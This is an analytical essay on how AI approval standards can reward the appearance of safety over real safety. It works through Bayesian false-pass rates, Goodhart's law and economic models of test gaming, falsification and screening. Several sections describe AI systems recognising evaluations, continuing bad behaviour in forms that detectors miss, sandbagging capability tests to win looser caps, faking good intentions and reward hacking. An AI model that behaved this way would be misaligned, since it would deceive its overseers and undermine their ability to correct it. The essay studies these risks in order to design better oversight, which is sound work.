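# Approval standards that reward producing evidence of AI safety rather than producing safety

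## How a test for approval can stop measuring safety

An approval standard is a rule stating what evidence an overseer must see before approving an AI system. The overseer, who decides whether to approve the system, may be a regulator, a company's board or safety committee, or a customer. The developer is the company that builds the system and seeks approval for it. Regulators have long used similar standards for medicines and aircraft, and some AI companies and the European Union now use versions of them for the most capable models. The overseer cares about safety, but approval depends on the evidence. Anything that improves the evidence brings the developer closer to approval. Making the system safer is one way to improve the evidence, but it is often expensive.

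In the simplest version of the problem, a system is either safe or unsafe, and the developer gains from approval either way. The overseer cannot observe whether the system is safe and sees only evidence, such as test scores, a written argument, and perhaps an outside reviewer's report. Real safety comes in degrees and depends on where people use the system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue to an evaluator that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument applies to one particular deployment, and the estimated probability of catastrophe must stay below a stated threshold, for example 0.1%. Treating systems as simply safe or unsafe omits that detail but keeps the arithmetic easy, and the problem also arises in more detailed versions.

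### What a pass is worth

A pass should raise the overseer's confidence only to the extent that safe systems pass more often than unsafe ones. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds(safe, given a pass) = odds(safe beforehand) × P(pass | safe) ÷ P(pass | unsafe)

The last term, the probability that an unsafe system meets the approval standard, is the false-pass rate. Suppose 90% of systems are safe (odds of 9 to 1), 95% of safe systems pass, and the false-pass rate is 10%. The ratio is 9.5, so a pass raises the odds to 85.5 to 1 and the overseer's confidence from 90% to 98.8%. If developers then find ways to get unsafe systems through, the false-pass rate could climb to 80% while the reports the overseer sees look as good as before. The ratio would drop to about 1.19, and a pass would raise confidence only from 90% to 91.4%.

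Looking at the whole industry does not help much either. The table compares three situations for 1,000 systems.

| Situation | Unsafe systems | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Total passes | Share of passes that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before developers respond | 100 | 855 | 10 | 865 | 98.8% |
| Developers game the test | 100 | 855 | 80 | 935 | 91.4% |
| Developers make 80 systems safe | 20 | 931 | 2 | 933 | 99.8% |

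An overseer who counts passes sees 935 in one case and 933 in the other, and could reasonably take both as good results. But the 935 include 80 unsafe systems, while the 933 include only two. After the gaming, failing the test also no longer means that a system is probably unsafe. Two thirds of the systems that failed before the gaming were unsafe, but 45 of the 65 that fail afterwards are safe.

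These figures are invented, and the results depend heavily on how many systems are safe to begin with. If only half were safe, the same gaming would cut the confidence that a pass justifies from 90.5% to 54.3%. If we read the 0.1% threshold as the maximum permitted chance that an approved system is unsafe, an overseer who starts out 90% confident that a system is safe needs a test that passes fewer than about 0.9% of unsafe systems.

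The direct way to measure an approval test's false-pass rate is to run it on systems known to be unsafe and count how many pass. Planted-flaw tests, also called auditing games, do this. Auditors examine a model that has deliberately been given a hidden flaw, and the organisers count how often they find it. A record of approvals can't give the false-pass rate, because it doesn't show which approved systems were unsafe. Accidents after release give some information, but only late.

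### Who responds to the standard, and by what routes

An approval standard can change both how a developer spends money and how its model behaves. The developer's managers compare the cost of safety work with the cost of better-looking results and spend accordingly, a choice economists have modelled formally. The model can change without anyone deciding that it should. Training pushes it towards whatever scores well, so if the approval test, or something close to it, feeds into the score, the model moves towards passing.

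*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, draws the same distinction. Its example of the deliberate kind is Volkswagen's software for recognising emissions tests, and it adds that a model can come to fit the test conditions without any such instruction. But the essay goes too far in claiming that models learn from an evaluation while they are taking it, because running a test does not ordinarily change a model's weights. The test has to influence training in some other way. Test questions can leak into the training data, as the essay reports for GPT-4, developers can reward the model on similar tasks, or they can train several candidates and keep the one that scored best. An overseer can ask about each of these.

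Teaching to the evaluation means improving a model's results on the approval tests without improving its behavior as much outside them. If the overseer checks whether a model refuses a list of dangerous requests, the developer can train it on similar requests until it refuses everything on the list. The model may still be just as willing to help when a user words one of those requests differently.

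Many standards rely on a detector, a tool that flags bad behaviour in a model. It may be a classifier on the model's outputs, a probe on its internal activations (the numbers passing through the network as it runs), or a monitor on its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer). Training against a detector means rewarding the model for not setting it off. The model can earn the same reward by dropping the bad behaviour or by continuing it in a form the detector misses.

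The usual protection is a held-out test, meaning a test or detector that the developer uses neither to train models nor to choose between candidates. People tend to forget the second condition, but a developer who never trains on a test still optimises against it by discarding models until one passes.

Selective reporting requires no change to the model. If a test passes unsafe systems 10% of the time, a developer who runs fifteen independent versions of it on an unsafe system and reports only the best result will have a pass to show 79% of the time, which does about as much damage as in the worked example. (Repeated tests of one system are never fully independent, so the true figure would be lower.) Developers have plenty of tests to choose from. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single multidimensional safety protocol applied consistently across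 the leading models; organisations differed in the attacks they assumed, the number of attempts they allowed and the judges they used. Clymer and colleagues recommend that overseers review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, so that somebody has the job of presenting what the developer left out.

Safety-washing is presenting work or results as evidence of safety when they show little about it. For example, a developer might publish a long report on a test that nearly every model passes, safe or not. The score can be accurate, but the overseer errs by accepting it as evidence of safety, because safe and unsafe models were about equally likely to pass from the beginning (a ratio close to 1).

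A test can also stop measuring safety because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a December 2026 news report by РБК-Україна on an article by OpenAI, relays the company's view that models can recognise test patterns and adjust their answers to score higher. This can raise the false-pass rate even when the developer is honest.

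### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law. A measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or systems optimise for the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy in 1975, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure for control purposes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. Its formal set-up is an approval standard in which a regulator cares about a goal G, can observe only a measure M, and permits every state of the system in which M reaches some threshold c.

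Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M = G + error, then choosing high values of M also chooses lucky errors. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model and submits the one with the best safety score. That version is probably somewhat safer than the average, and its score probably flatters it. When goal and error are both normally distributed, and the error averages zero, the expected value of the goal is

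E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) × σ²(G) ÷ (σ²(G) + σ²(error))

where μ is the average score. If half of the variation in scores is noise, a model that scores ten points above average is on average five points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind to beat, because an overseer who knows the noise can discount for it. The discount depends on well-behaved errors, however. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, measure and goal correlate negatively among the top scores. A scoring bug that now and then hands out a near-perfect mark would be an error of roughly that sort, and an overseer who picked the very best scores would be picking the bugs.

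Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes systems into a range where the old relationship between score and safety no longer holds. Suppose that, among ordinary models, those that refuse more dangerous requests are safer, so the overseer requires models to refuse 99.9% of such requests. The few models that reach this figure do so by refusing any request that contains an alarming word, and at that level the score measures sensitivity to vocabulary. No amount of data from ordinary models would have revealed this change, which is why *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of Goodhart as harder to anticipate.

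In causal Goodhart, the overseer's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and safety. If careful companies build safer systems and also write longer safety documents, length predicts safety. Once an overseer requires long documents, every company writes them, and length no longer predicts safety. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel from model training. If longer answers tend to be better only because length and quality both come from having more to say, selecting for length makes answers longer but not better.

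Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals, and most gaming of approval is of this kind. In one version, which Manheim and Garrabrant write as a sum, the regulator's incentive changes the agent's goal to its original goal plus the regulator's measure. A developer then pursues profit, or whatever it wanted before, plus a passing score. The sum leaves out the overseer's actual goal unless the developer already shared it. The other party can also be the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this possibility out of its results because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate the measure, but it warned that its findings might not hold once stronger models could. OpenAI's later remarks on models that recognise test patterns suggest that the warning was sensible.

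*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that plain regression to the mean doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The first objection has some force for approval standards, where the category has to cover both a company hiding bad results and a model behaving well because it has noticed the test. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that a gap between test results and later behaviour does not show which of the four mechanisms produced it, and that identifying the mechanism takes separate evidence. The mechanism matters because the remedies differ. For example, testing again with new questions corrects for a lucky result but does nothing about a model that recognises tests.

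### An early warning about tests for deception

By the spring of 2023, AI safety researchers had stated this worry clearly on their forums. In late April, Akash (2023) argued in *Reframing the burden of proof* that companies should have to prove their models safe, instead of leaving auditors to prove them dangerous. On 27 April, a commenter replied with a passage credited only to "Evan". It comes from *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger posted in the week of 13 to 19 March 2023.

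Hubinger worries about deceptive models, which behave well when tested but have aims that would lead them to behave differently later. Checking a model for deception might be harder than building a non-deceptive one, because the tester faces a capable opponent that is trying to escape notice, while a developer who prevents deception from arising does not necessarily face one. This reverses the usual assumption behind inspection. He then supposes that regulators settle on one check, such as an outside auditor who tests behaviour but sees neither the model's internals nor its earlier versions from training. If passing that check became synonymous with safety, he writes, it could become "essentially impossible" to get companies to put real effort into making models non-deceptive.

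He did not extend this to tests of a model's capabilities. Developers can train a model directly on a task, and a model that fakes incompetence then scores badly, so training discourages the pretence. But a model that fakes good intentions scores as well as one that has them, so training does nothing to discourage the faking. *When can we trust model evaluations?*, his follow-up from July 2023, draws the same contrast.

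The post offers an argument and no data. Hubinger presented his claim that detection is harder than prevention as a conjecture. I trust his point about incentives more because it requires far fewer assumptions. It holds for any flaw that the accepted test misses, deceptive or not, because once passing the test is enough for approval, the overseer doesn't reward the developer for further work on that flaw. "Essentially impossible" still seems too strong to me, since companies also face lawsuits, customers and their own employees. Hubinger proposed evaluating whether the developer understands what model it got and why, with stricter demands as models become more capable. He admitted that nobody knew how to formalise such a standard, and he wanted to keep behavioural tests alongside it.

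### The case for requiring evidence anyway

The opposing view is that without a standard, developers may produce very little safety evidence, because it costs money and can embarrass them. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, holds that those who put AI systems into the world should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. It quotes with approval a proposal by three advocacy groups not to rely on companies' good will or on under-resourced enforcement agencies. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that high-risk industries with mature risk management already place the burden of proof on the developer.

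InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that common standards would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. OpenAI says it put itself at a competitive disadvantage when it paused training of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards.

The worked example gives this side some support. With no standard, all 100 unsafe systems are released. The badly gamed standard is a poor filter, but it stops 20 of them, though it also refuses 45 safe systems. The larger danger is that an overseer keeps treating a pass as a 98.8% chance that a system is safe and relaxes other precautions as a result, or that a developer pays for the gaming out of its safety budget. Akash and Hubinger also disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both want developers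 to carry a burden of proof, but Hubinger objects to letting one kind of test define what counts as proof.

### Where overseers approve on evidence today

Most such decisions about frontier models still happen inside the companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company's Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards as capabilities increase. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported a rewrite of the framework in August.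 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues, among other claims, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It is disputed how far a bad result would bind Anthropic. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list by the critic Nathan Calvin, who says the third version of the company's scaling policy abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk.

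The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission describes its Code of Practice as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, signatories set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed, so the developer again makes the first decision to approve or reject its own model. For high-risk systems, the Act combines assessment before sale with incident reporting and surveillance afterwards. InfoCom reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed requiring every laboratory to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set capability limit. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

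## What economic models of approval predict

The example of 1,000 systems assumed that 100 were unsafe whatever test the overseer used. Economists who model approval drop that assumption. In their models, applicants know the standard in advance and decide whether to apply, whether to fake the result, and which parts of the work to neglect. Most of these models concern drugs, cars or employees, and the versions written for AI are very recent. The models show under what conditions applicants benefit from gaming a test, and an overseer can change some of those conditions. None of the models measures how often AI developers game tests.

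### Who applies

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) describes a regulator and a drug company. Only the company knows whether its drug works, and the regulator has no idea how many drugs on offer are useless. The company can pay $10 million for a trial that passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of good ones.

Suppose applying for approval costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing the trial. If approval earns $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect only $5 million in earnings, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug works. If approval earns $1 billion, the company can expect $50 million in earnings, or $40 million after costs, so it applies. If there are 20 useless drugs for every good one, then on average one useless drug passes for every 0.8 good ones, and 56% of approvals go to useless drugs, even though the trial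 is as accurate as before.

A company can expect to profit from bluffing, or seeking approval for a drug it knows is useless, when the false-pass rate multiplied by the value of approval exceeds the cost of trying. If approval is worth $1 billion and trying costs $10 million, the break-even rate is 1%. When Bates and colleagues tighten the test so that only 0.5% of useless drugs pass, bluffers lose an average of $5 million each.

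The relevant cost is what the applicant would lose by failing. A developer with a finished AI system has already paid for the training, so only the extra cost of the evaluation counts. If an evaluation cost $5 million and approval were worth $1 billion (both figures invented), a developer with an unsafe system would apply unless the false-pass rate was below 0.5%.

The regulator can limit what a pass is worth instead of tightening the test. Bates and colleagues do this with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that the regulator computes from the evidence, and it averages at most 1 when the drug is useless. Large values are strong evidence that the drug works. The regulator can get an e-value by dividing the probability of the observed result for a good drug by its probability for a useless one. In the trial above, a pass scores 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 and a fail scores 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about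 0.21. A useless drug therefore averages 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.21, which is 1.

The regulator then lets the company earn at most the cost of the trial times the e-value, which is $160 million after a pass and about $2 million after a fail. On average, a useless drug can earn no more than the $10 million its maker spent, so bluffing is no longer profitable. A good drug can still earn about $128 million on average. Bates and colleagues also prove the converse, that any scheme that makes bluffing unprofitable must cap earnings at the trial's cost times some e-value. The proof covers companies that are neutral or averse to risk, so a start-up gambling with the last of its investors' money might still apply with a useless drug.

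The simple version would fail if a company could keep testing until it got a lucky result. If the $10 million bought three independent tries, a useless drug would pass at least once 14.3% of the time, and bluffing would be profitable even when approval earned only $100 million. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, October 2026) addresses a company that watches the evidence come in and stops when it likes. The paper replaces the e-value with an e-process, a running score whose average for a useless product is at most 1 no matter when the company chooses to stop.

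This allows rewards in stages. A useless product's score has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. A regulator who charges $10 million for entry could let the company earn $50 million when the score reaches 10 and another $500 million when it reaches 100. For a useless product, each reward is worth at most $5 million on average, so the two together are worth no more than the entry fee and the company can't expect to profit. Rewards can also take forms other than money. Chugg and colleagues mention the scope of a market authorisation, and the closest equivalent for AI would be a release that widens as the evidence accumulates. Under their contract, the company pays once, at entry. Bates and colleagues had already developed a sequential version that allows a cost for each round, but it fixes the number of rounds in advance.

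All of these contracts count every observation towards the score. They protect against a developer who stops testing when the results happen to look good, but not against one who runs tests in private and discards the bad results.

Bates and colleagues state that no hidden action by the applicant affects the outcome in their model. A useless drug passes 5% of the time whatever its maker does, so the maker can exploit the test only by applying. If gaming raised the false-pass rate to 80%, as in the example of 1,000 systems, the maker would expect a profit of $70 million even in the case where approval earns $100 million.

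The assumption that applicants know whether their product is safe is also doubtful for AI. Suppose a developer thinks its system has a 20% chance of being safe and faces the strict test, which passes 0.5% of unsafe systems and still passes 80% of safe ones. The developer expects a 16.4% chance of passing. With approval worth $1 billion, that chance is worth $164 million, far more than the $10 million cost of applying, so it applies. The strict test still filters well, because nearly 98% of the systems that pass from such developers would be safe, but it no longer deters these developers from applying.

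### Faking the result

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models applicants who can tamper with a test's input. Its main example is a car whose software lowers its emissions during the test, as Volkswagen's did. Other examples are teachers who teach to the test and banks that hide assets from a stress test. Each applicant has a true quality, and the overseer wants to approve those at zero or above, but every applicant wants approval. An applicant can secretly make the test show a higher quality than the true one. Larger exaggerations are worse for the applicant, either because they are technically harder or because it expects a larger fine and more damage to its reputation if someone finds out.

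Suppose applicants' quality is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and those below 0 are non-compliant. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant, and faking a higher reading costs twice the gap between that reading and the applicant's true quality. An overseer who ignores faking approves any reading of 0 or more. An applicant at −0.3 can then spend 0.6 to appear at 0 and gain 1. Every non-compliant applicant above −0.5 can profit in the same way, so half of the non-compliant applicants pass.

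The overseer needs a standard that no non-compliant applicant wants to fake. Among these applicants, the one just below 0 is closest to the standard, and faking a standard of x costs it 2x. At x = 0.5 that cost is 1, the full value of approval, so neither this applicant nor anyone worse has a reason to fake. Applicants between 0 and 0.5 deserve approval but miss the standard. Faking costs them less than 1, so they fake and pass. A standard of 0.5 therefore passes every applicant who should pass and no others.

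No test can separate the two groups perfectly if every compliant applicant stays honest. Applicants will fake any reading that guarantees approval if their true value is no more than 0.5 below it. To exclude noncompliant applicants, all such readings must therefore be 0.5 or above, and a compliant applicant at 0.2 can only reach them by faking. Perez-Richet and Skreta use the term "productive falsification" for faking that serves the overseer's purpose, and they prove that optimal tests have to rely on it.

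Compliant applicants between 0 and 0.5 have to fake to pass, and on average they spend half the value of approval doing so. If the cost of faking doubled to 4 times the distance, the overseer could lower the standard to 0.25, and half as many applicants would have to fake. Compliant applicants therefore gain from heavier penalties for faking, provided that faking is already expensive enough for the test to separate compliant from noncompliant applicants perfectly.

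When faking costs only 0.8 times the distance, the overseer cannot separate compliant and noncompliant applicants perfectly. Even if the standard is 1, the highest possible quality, an applicant just below 0 can reach it for about 0.8, and every applicant above −0.25 gains by faking. The overseer's best option is to approve honest applicants between −0.25 and 0 just often enough that they gain nothing by faking. For example, an applicant at −0.1 would spend 0.88 on faking and come out 0.12 ahead. If the overseer approves honest readings of −0.1 with a probability of 12%, the applicant does equally well by telling the truth. (The model assumes that it then tells the truth; a slightly higher probability would ensure this.) In general, the overseer approves an applicant with quality s between −0.25 and 0 with probability 0.2 + 0.8s. The compliant applicants all fake a quality of 1 and pass.

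| Cost of faking | Approval rule | Non-compliant applicants who pass | Compliant applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × distance | Any reading of 0 or more | 50% | 100% |
| 2 × distance | Any reading of 0.5 or more | 0% | 100% |
| 0.8 × distance | Any reading of 0 or more | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 × distance | Only a reading of 1 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.8 × distance | A reading of 1, plus a small chance for readings below it | 2.5% | 100% |

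It is hard to imagine a regulator knowingly approving one in eight of the systems that failed by a certain margin. Raising the standard is more practical, and in this case it provides most of the benefit. If the average applicant is bad enough that approving everyone would be harmful, and faking is easy, the optimal test is even harsher and also rejects some compliant applicants at random. Otherwise, very bad applicants would also find it worthwhile to fake.

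When faking takes no money or effort, the overseer in this model learns nothing from any test, so it approves everybody if the average applicant is worth approving and rejects everybody if not. Some kinds of faking in AI may be close to this case. Training a system on requests that resemble the test can be cheap, and a system that recognises tests may behave well during them without anyone spending money or effort to make it do so.

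A test can still be useful if the overseer can detect faking. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when the overseer can see exactly how much the applicant fakes, the test should have more than two possible results. Suppose 30% of systems are safe and worth 1 to the overseer, 70% are unsafe and worth −1, and faking is free. The applicant decides how to fake before it knows whether its system is safe. Without detection, the overseer would reject every system. With detection, it can use a test with three results. Safe systems get a clear pass two thirds of the time and a borderline result otherwise, while unsafe systems get a borderline result one time in seven and fail otherwise.

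If nobody fakes, a borderline system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the overseer is just willing to approve it. If the applicant makes even a few unsafe systems look safe, most borderline systems are unsafe, and an overseer who can see the faking rejects them all. The applicant would gain some clear passes but lose every borderline approval. It gets approval 40% of the time whether it stays honest or fakes as much as it can get away with, so it has no reason to fake. The overseer gets two thirds of the value it would get with perfect information. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, with two kinds of system, the best test of this sort always secures at least half of that value. An overseer who could commit to rejecting anyone who fakes would get all of it.

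These results assume perfect detection, and the paper offers only an intuition that imperfect detection would also help. A larger omission is that the model fixes each applicant's quality, so a developer who falls short of the standard can fake or give up, but can't do more safety work. In reality, a higher standard might persuade some developers to build safer systems, and how many would depend on how much safety costs compared with faking.

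*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) finds a limit to how well longer testing can expose an applicant who is only pretending to be good. In its model, a principal, such as an employer or a regulator, has an agent on probation who is permanently good or bad. A bad agent can imitate a good one for as long as it keeps paying a cost, and the imitation has no value in itself. At every moment the principal can hire, fire or keep testing. A test can look for successes, which only good behaviour produces, or for failures, which only bad behaviour produces.

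The difficulty is that a strong test makes imitation worthwhile. Once the bad agent imitates, both types behave alike and the test stops telling them apart. The principal therefore has to keep tests weak enough that the bad agent doesn't bother. Cetemen and Dilmé write the condition as

pass rate × (H − V) + fail rate × (V − F) ≤ cost of imitation

where H is what the agent gets if hired, F what it gets if fired, and V what a bad agent can currently expect. The pass rate is how often a well-behaved agent would produce a success, and the fail rate how often a badly behaved one would produce a failure. An agent close to being fired has little left to lose, so V − F is small and the principal can search hard for failures. An agent close to being hired has little left to gain, and the principal can search hard for successes. Except at isolated points, she looks for only one of the two at a time.

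In one of their examples, hiring a good agent is worth 1 to the principal and hiring a bad one −1, while the agent values being hired at 1 and being fired at −1. Probation costs the principal 0.25 per unit of time. By their formula, if imitation costs 1 or less per unit of time, she never tests and decides immediately based on what she already believes. If imitation costs 1.6, she tests agents she is unsure about, and probation leads to correct but late decisions. She looks for failures when she thinks the chance of a good agent is below about 34%, and for successes when she thinks it is higher.

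A principal who can commit in advance keeps the same test running throughout, even once she is nearly certain about the agent. Without commitment, she would be tempted to stop early. This is a reason for an overseer of AI to fix the length and terms of a trial deployment beforehand. The approach again depends on imitation being difficult. If a system can behave well on probation with almost no effort, there is almost no room for a useful test.

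### Effort that goes where the test looks

A developer can also produce misleading evidence without faking anything, by working hard on what the test covers and neglecting the rest. The classic treatment is Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask model, in which an employer pays an agent who divides effort among several tasks. The agent shifts effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure.

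Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this to AI systems trained or rewarded on an evaluation. A system's output has several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system has a fixed amount of effort to distribute, with diminishing returns on each quality. It behaves as if it gave each quality a weight:

- covered by the evaluation: λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true importance
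- not covered: (1 − λ) × true importance

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures the influence of the evaluation relative to that of the designer's real aims. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing a system's behavior with and without evaluation.

Suppose two qualities are equally important, refusing the dangerous requests on the test's list and refusing the same requests in other words. The system has 100 units of effort, each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the reward weight on the first quality equals its true importance. The ideal split is 50 to 50. At λ = 0.5, the system spends 80 units on the listed requests and 20 on the reworded ones, and loses about 5% of the value it could have produced. At λ = 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is about 23%. In both cases the system really has improved at refusing the listed requests, but its performance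 on them has become a poor guide to how well it refuses the reworded ones, which nobody tested.

Wang and Huang's first proposition generalises the example, and the proof is correct. Whenever the evaluation has some influence but leaves out at least one quality, no uncovered quality gets more effort than it should, and the total value falls short of the ideal. They conclude that reward hacking, their term for scoring well without doing what the designer wanted, is a structural outcome that no training method will eliminate. That is right within the model, though the loss can be very small when λ is small or when the qualities tend to improve together.

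The second proposition concerns AI agents that use tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools bring at least 5,050. An evaluator who can run five checks per tool covers at most 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Under the model's assumptions, coverage falls towards zero as tools are added unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

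Wang and Huang then claim that the distortion must grow as coverage shrinks. Their proof cites the first proposition, which doesn't establish this, and simple cases contradict the claim. The table extends the square-root example to many equally important qualities, with λ at 0.5. In the middle column, each covered quality carries the same reward weight however many are covered. In the right-hand column, a fixed total reward is divided among the covered qualities, so each carries more weight when fewer are covered.

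| Share of qualities covered | Value lost, same reward weight per quality | Value lost, fixed total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80.3% |

If each tested quality carries a constant reward weight, a very narrow evaluation does little harm because it attracts little effort. If the total reward is fixed, the harm grows steeply as the evaluation narrows, which Wang and Huang say must happen. Approval looks more like the second case, since the reward for passing is the same whether the overseer tests two things or two hundred. Their conclusion therefore probably applies to approval standards, but it depends on a fixed total reward, an assumption they did not state.

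A similar mistake affects their distortion index, which a developer is meant to compute before release to predict where a system will go wrong. The index for a quality is its weight in the system's behaviour divided by its true importance. They state that an index above 1 means too much effort and an index below 1 too little, but total effort is fixed, so the result depends on how the index compares with the others. If the reward weight on the listed requests in the two-quality example falls from 1 to 0.9, the index for those requests becomes 0.95, yet they still receive 78 of the 100 units of effort. The ranking is more reliable, because among equally important qualities with the same returns to effort, the one with the higher index gets more.

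Other claims in the paper have no proof. Wang and Huang argue by intuition alone that covering more qualities and training better values into the system reinforce each other. They also conjecture that above some level of capability, a system will start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that beyond that point a more capable system may leave its designer worse off. Both conjectures need the extra assumption that the system can degrade the evaluation. The abstract's comparison with Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong, depends on these conjectures, not on the proved results. The paper has no experiments, but it proposes giving the same AI system more tools to see whether the qualities nobody evaluates get worse.

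The model is of limited help in deciding whether to have an approval standard, because at λ = 0 the system already distributes its effort ideally and evaluation can only do harm. The usual reason for a standard is that a developer might otherwise do too little safety work of any kind, which the model can't represent because it holds total effort fixed. It also assumes that every improvement raises the reward. Real approval usually has a threshold, and a developer who has cleared it gains nothing from further work, even on the qualities the overseer tests.

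### The AI system as the strategic party

In Wang and Huang's proved results, the AI system responds to the evaluation but can't misrepresent itself. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper from September, lets the system choose how well to score. The overseer, called the designer in the paper, doesn't know what the system can do or what it wants. The overseer commits to a rule that turns evaluation results into permissions, and the paper cites the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples of such rules. The system can then cheat twice, by misrepresenting itself in the evaluation and then by misusing the permissions it obtained.

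The central assumption is that a system can hide a capability but can't fake one. A system that can break into a server can deliberately fail a test of that skill, which researchers call sandbagging, but no system can pass the test without the skill. Capability tests therefore give a lower bound on what a system can do.

Bergemann and colleagues accept a weak reading of what an AI system "wants", in which its preferences are just a compact description of consistent behaviour. They add that sandbagging or feigned good behaviour could arise without any planning. If developers retrain or discard the systems they catch misbehaving, the ones that remain will tend to be those that misbehave only when nobody is looking.

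The main example is about when evaluation helps. A system deals with cases in which the right action is a number between 0 and 1. It can see the right action but prefers to overshoot it by an amount b, its bias. Its capability c is the highest action it can take. The overseer can't check each case, so it sets a cap on the system's actions, such as a spending limit. A low cap prevents overshooting but also blocks high actions when they are right. To balance these effects, the overseer would like a cap of 1 − b, or c if that is lower, so a more biased system should get a tighter cap.

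Suppose first that a system's bias b rises with its capability c, with b = 0.4c − 0.1, one of the cases the authors plot. A system with capability 1 has a bias of 0.3 and should get a cap of 0.7. A system with capability 0.8 has a bias of 0.22 and should get a cap of 0.78. The stronger system will therefore underperform in the evaluation to get the looser cap. To prevent this, the overseer must never let the cap fall as scores rise. Bergemann and colleagues prove that in this case the overseer can do no better than set one common cap for all systems. If capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1, that cap is about 0.75. The evaluation is useless here because the overseer could have set the same cap without it.

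If bias falls with capability, with b = 0.5 − 0.4c, the ideal cap is 0.9 for a system with capability 1 and 0.86 for one with capability 0.9. The stronger system gains nothing by pretending to be weak, and the weaker, more biased system would like the looser cap but can't reach the score required for it. The overseer therefore does as well as if it knew each system's capability and bias from the start. An evaluation can screen out misalignment in this case because it measures capability, which happens to reveal bias. When bias rises over one range of capability and falls over another, the best rule treats some middling systems alike and loosens the cap for those that prove very capable.

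The result thus depends on whether misalignment grows or shrinks as systems become more capable. Bergemann and colleagues treat this relationship as known and don't argue for either direction. Their result raises a concern about company frameworks that impose stricter conditions on more capable systems. If those conditions restrict what a system can do, and the system's behaviour responds to the restrictions, it can get more freedom by scoring low on capability. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which systems underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

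Good intentions have no equivalent of a capability test. In their second example, Bergemann and colleagues assume that all systems are equally capable, differ only in their bias, and can pass for one another. Hubinger drew the same contrast between intentions and capabilities, but he expected training to expose faked incompetence. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which systems resisted such training by never trying the behaviour it was meant to bring out.

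The model is static, and an overseer who keeps revising the rule as results come in would face a harder problem. The model also assumes that the system's bias lies on a known curve and that the overseer can only use caps. The paper leaves to later work the option of exploiting a system's uncertainty about whether it is being tested.

The most doubtful assumption is that nobody can counterfeit a capability. It is plausible for a system acting alone, but developers can raise a score without raising the capability, for example by letting test questions into the training data. In the favourable case above, the weaker and more biased system would then get the looser cap by giving memorised answers. Its developer would be like Perez-Richet and Skreta's applicants, who need only bear a cost to get a higher reading.

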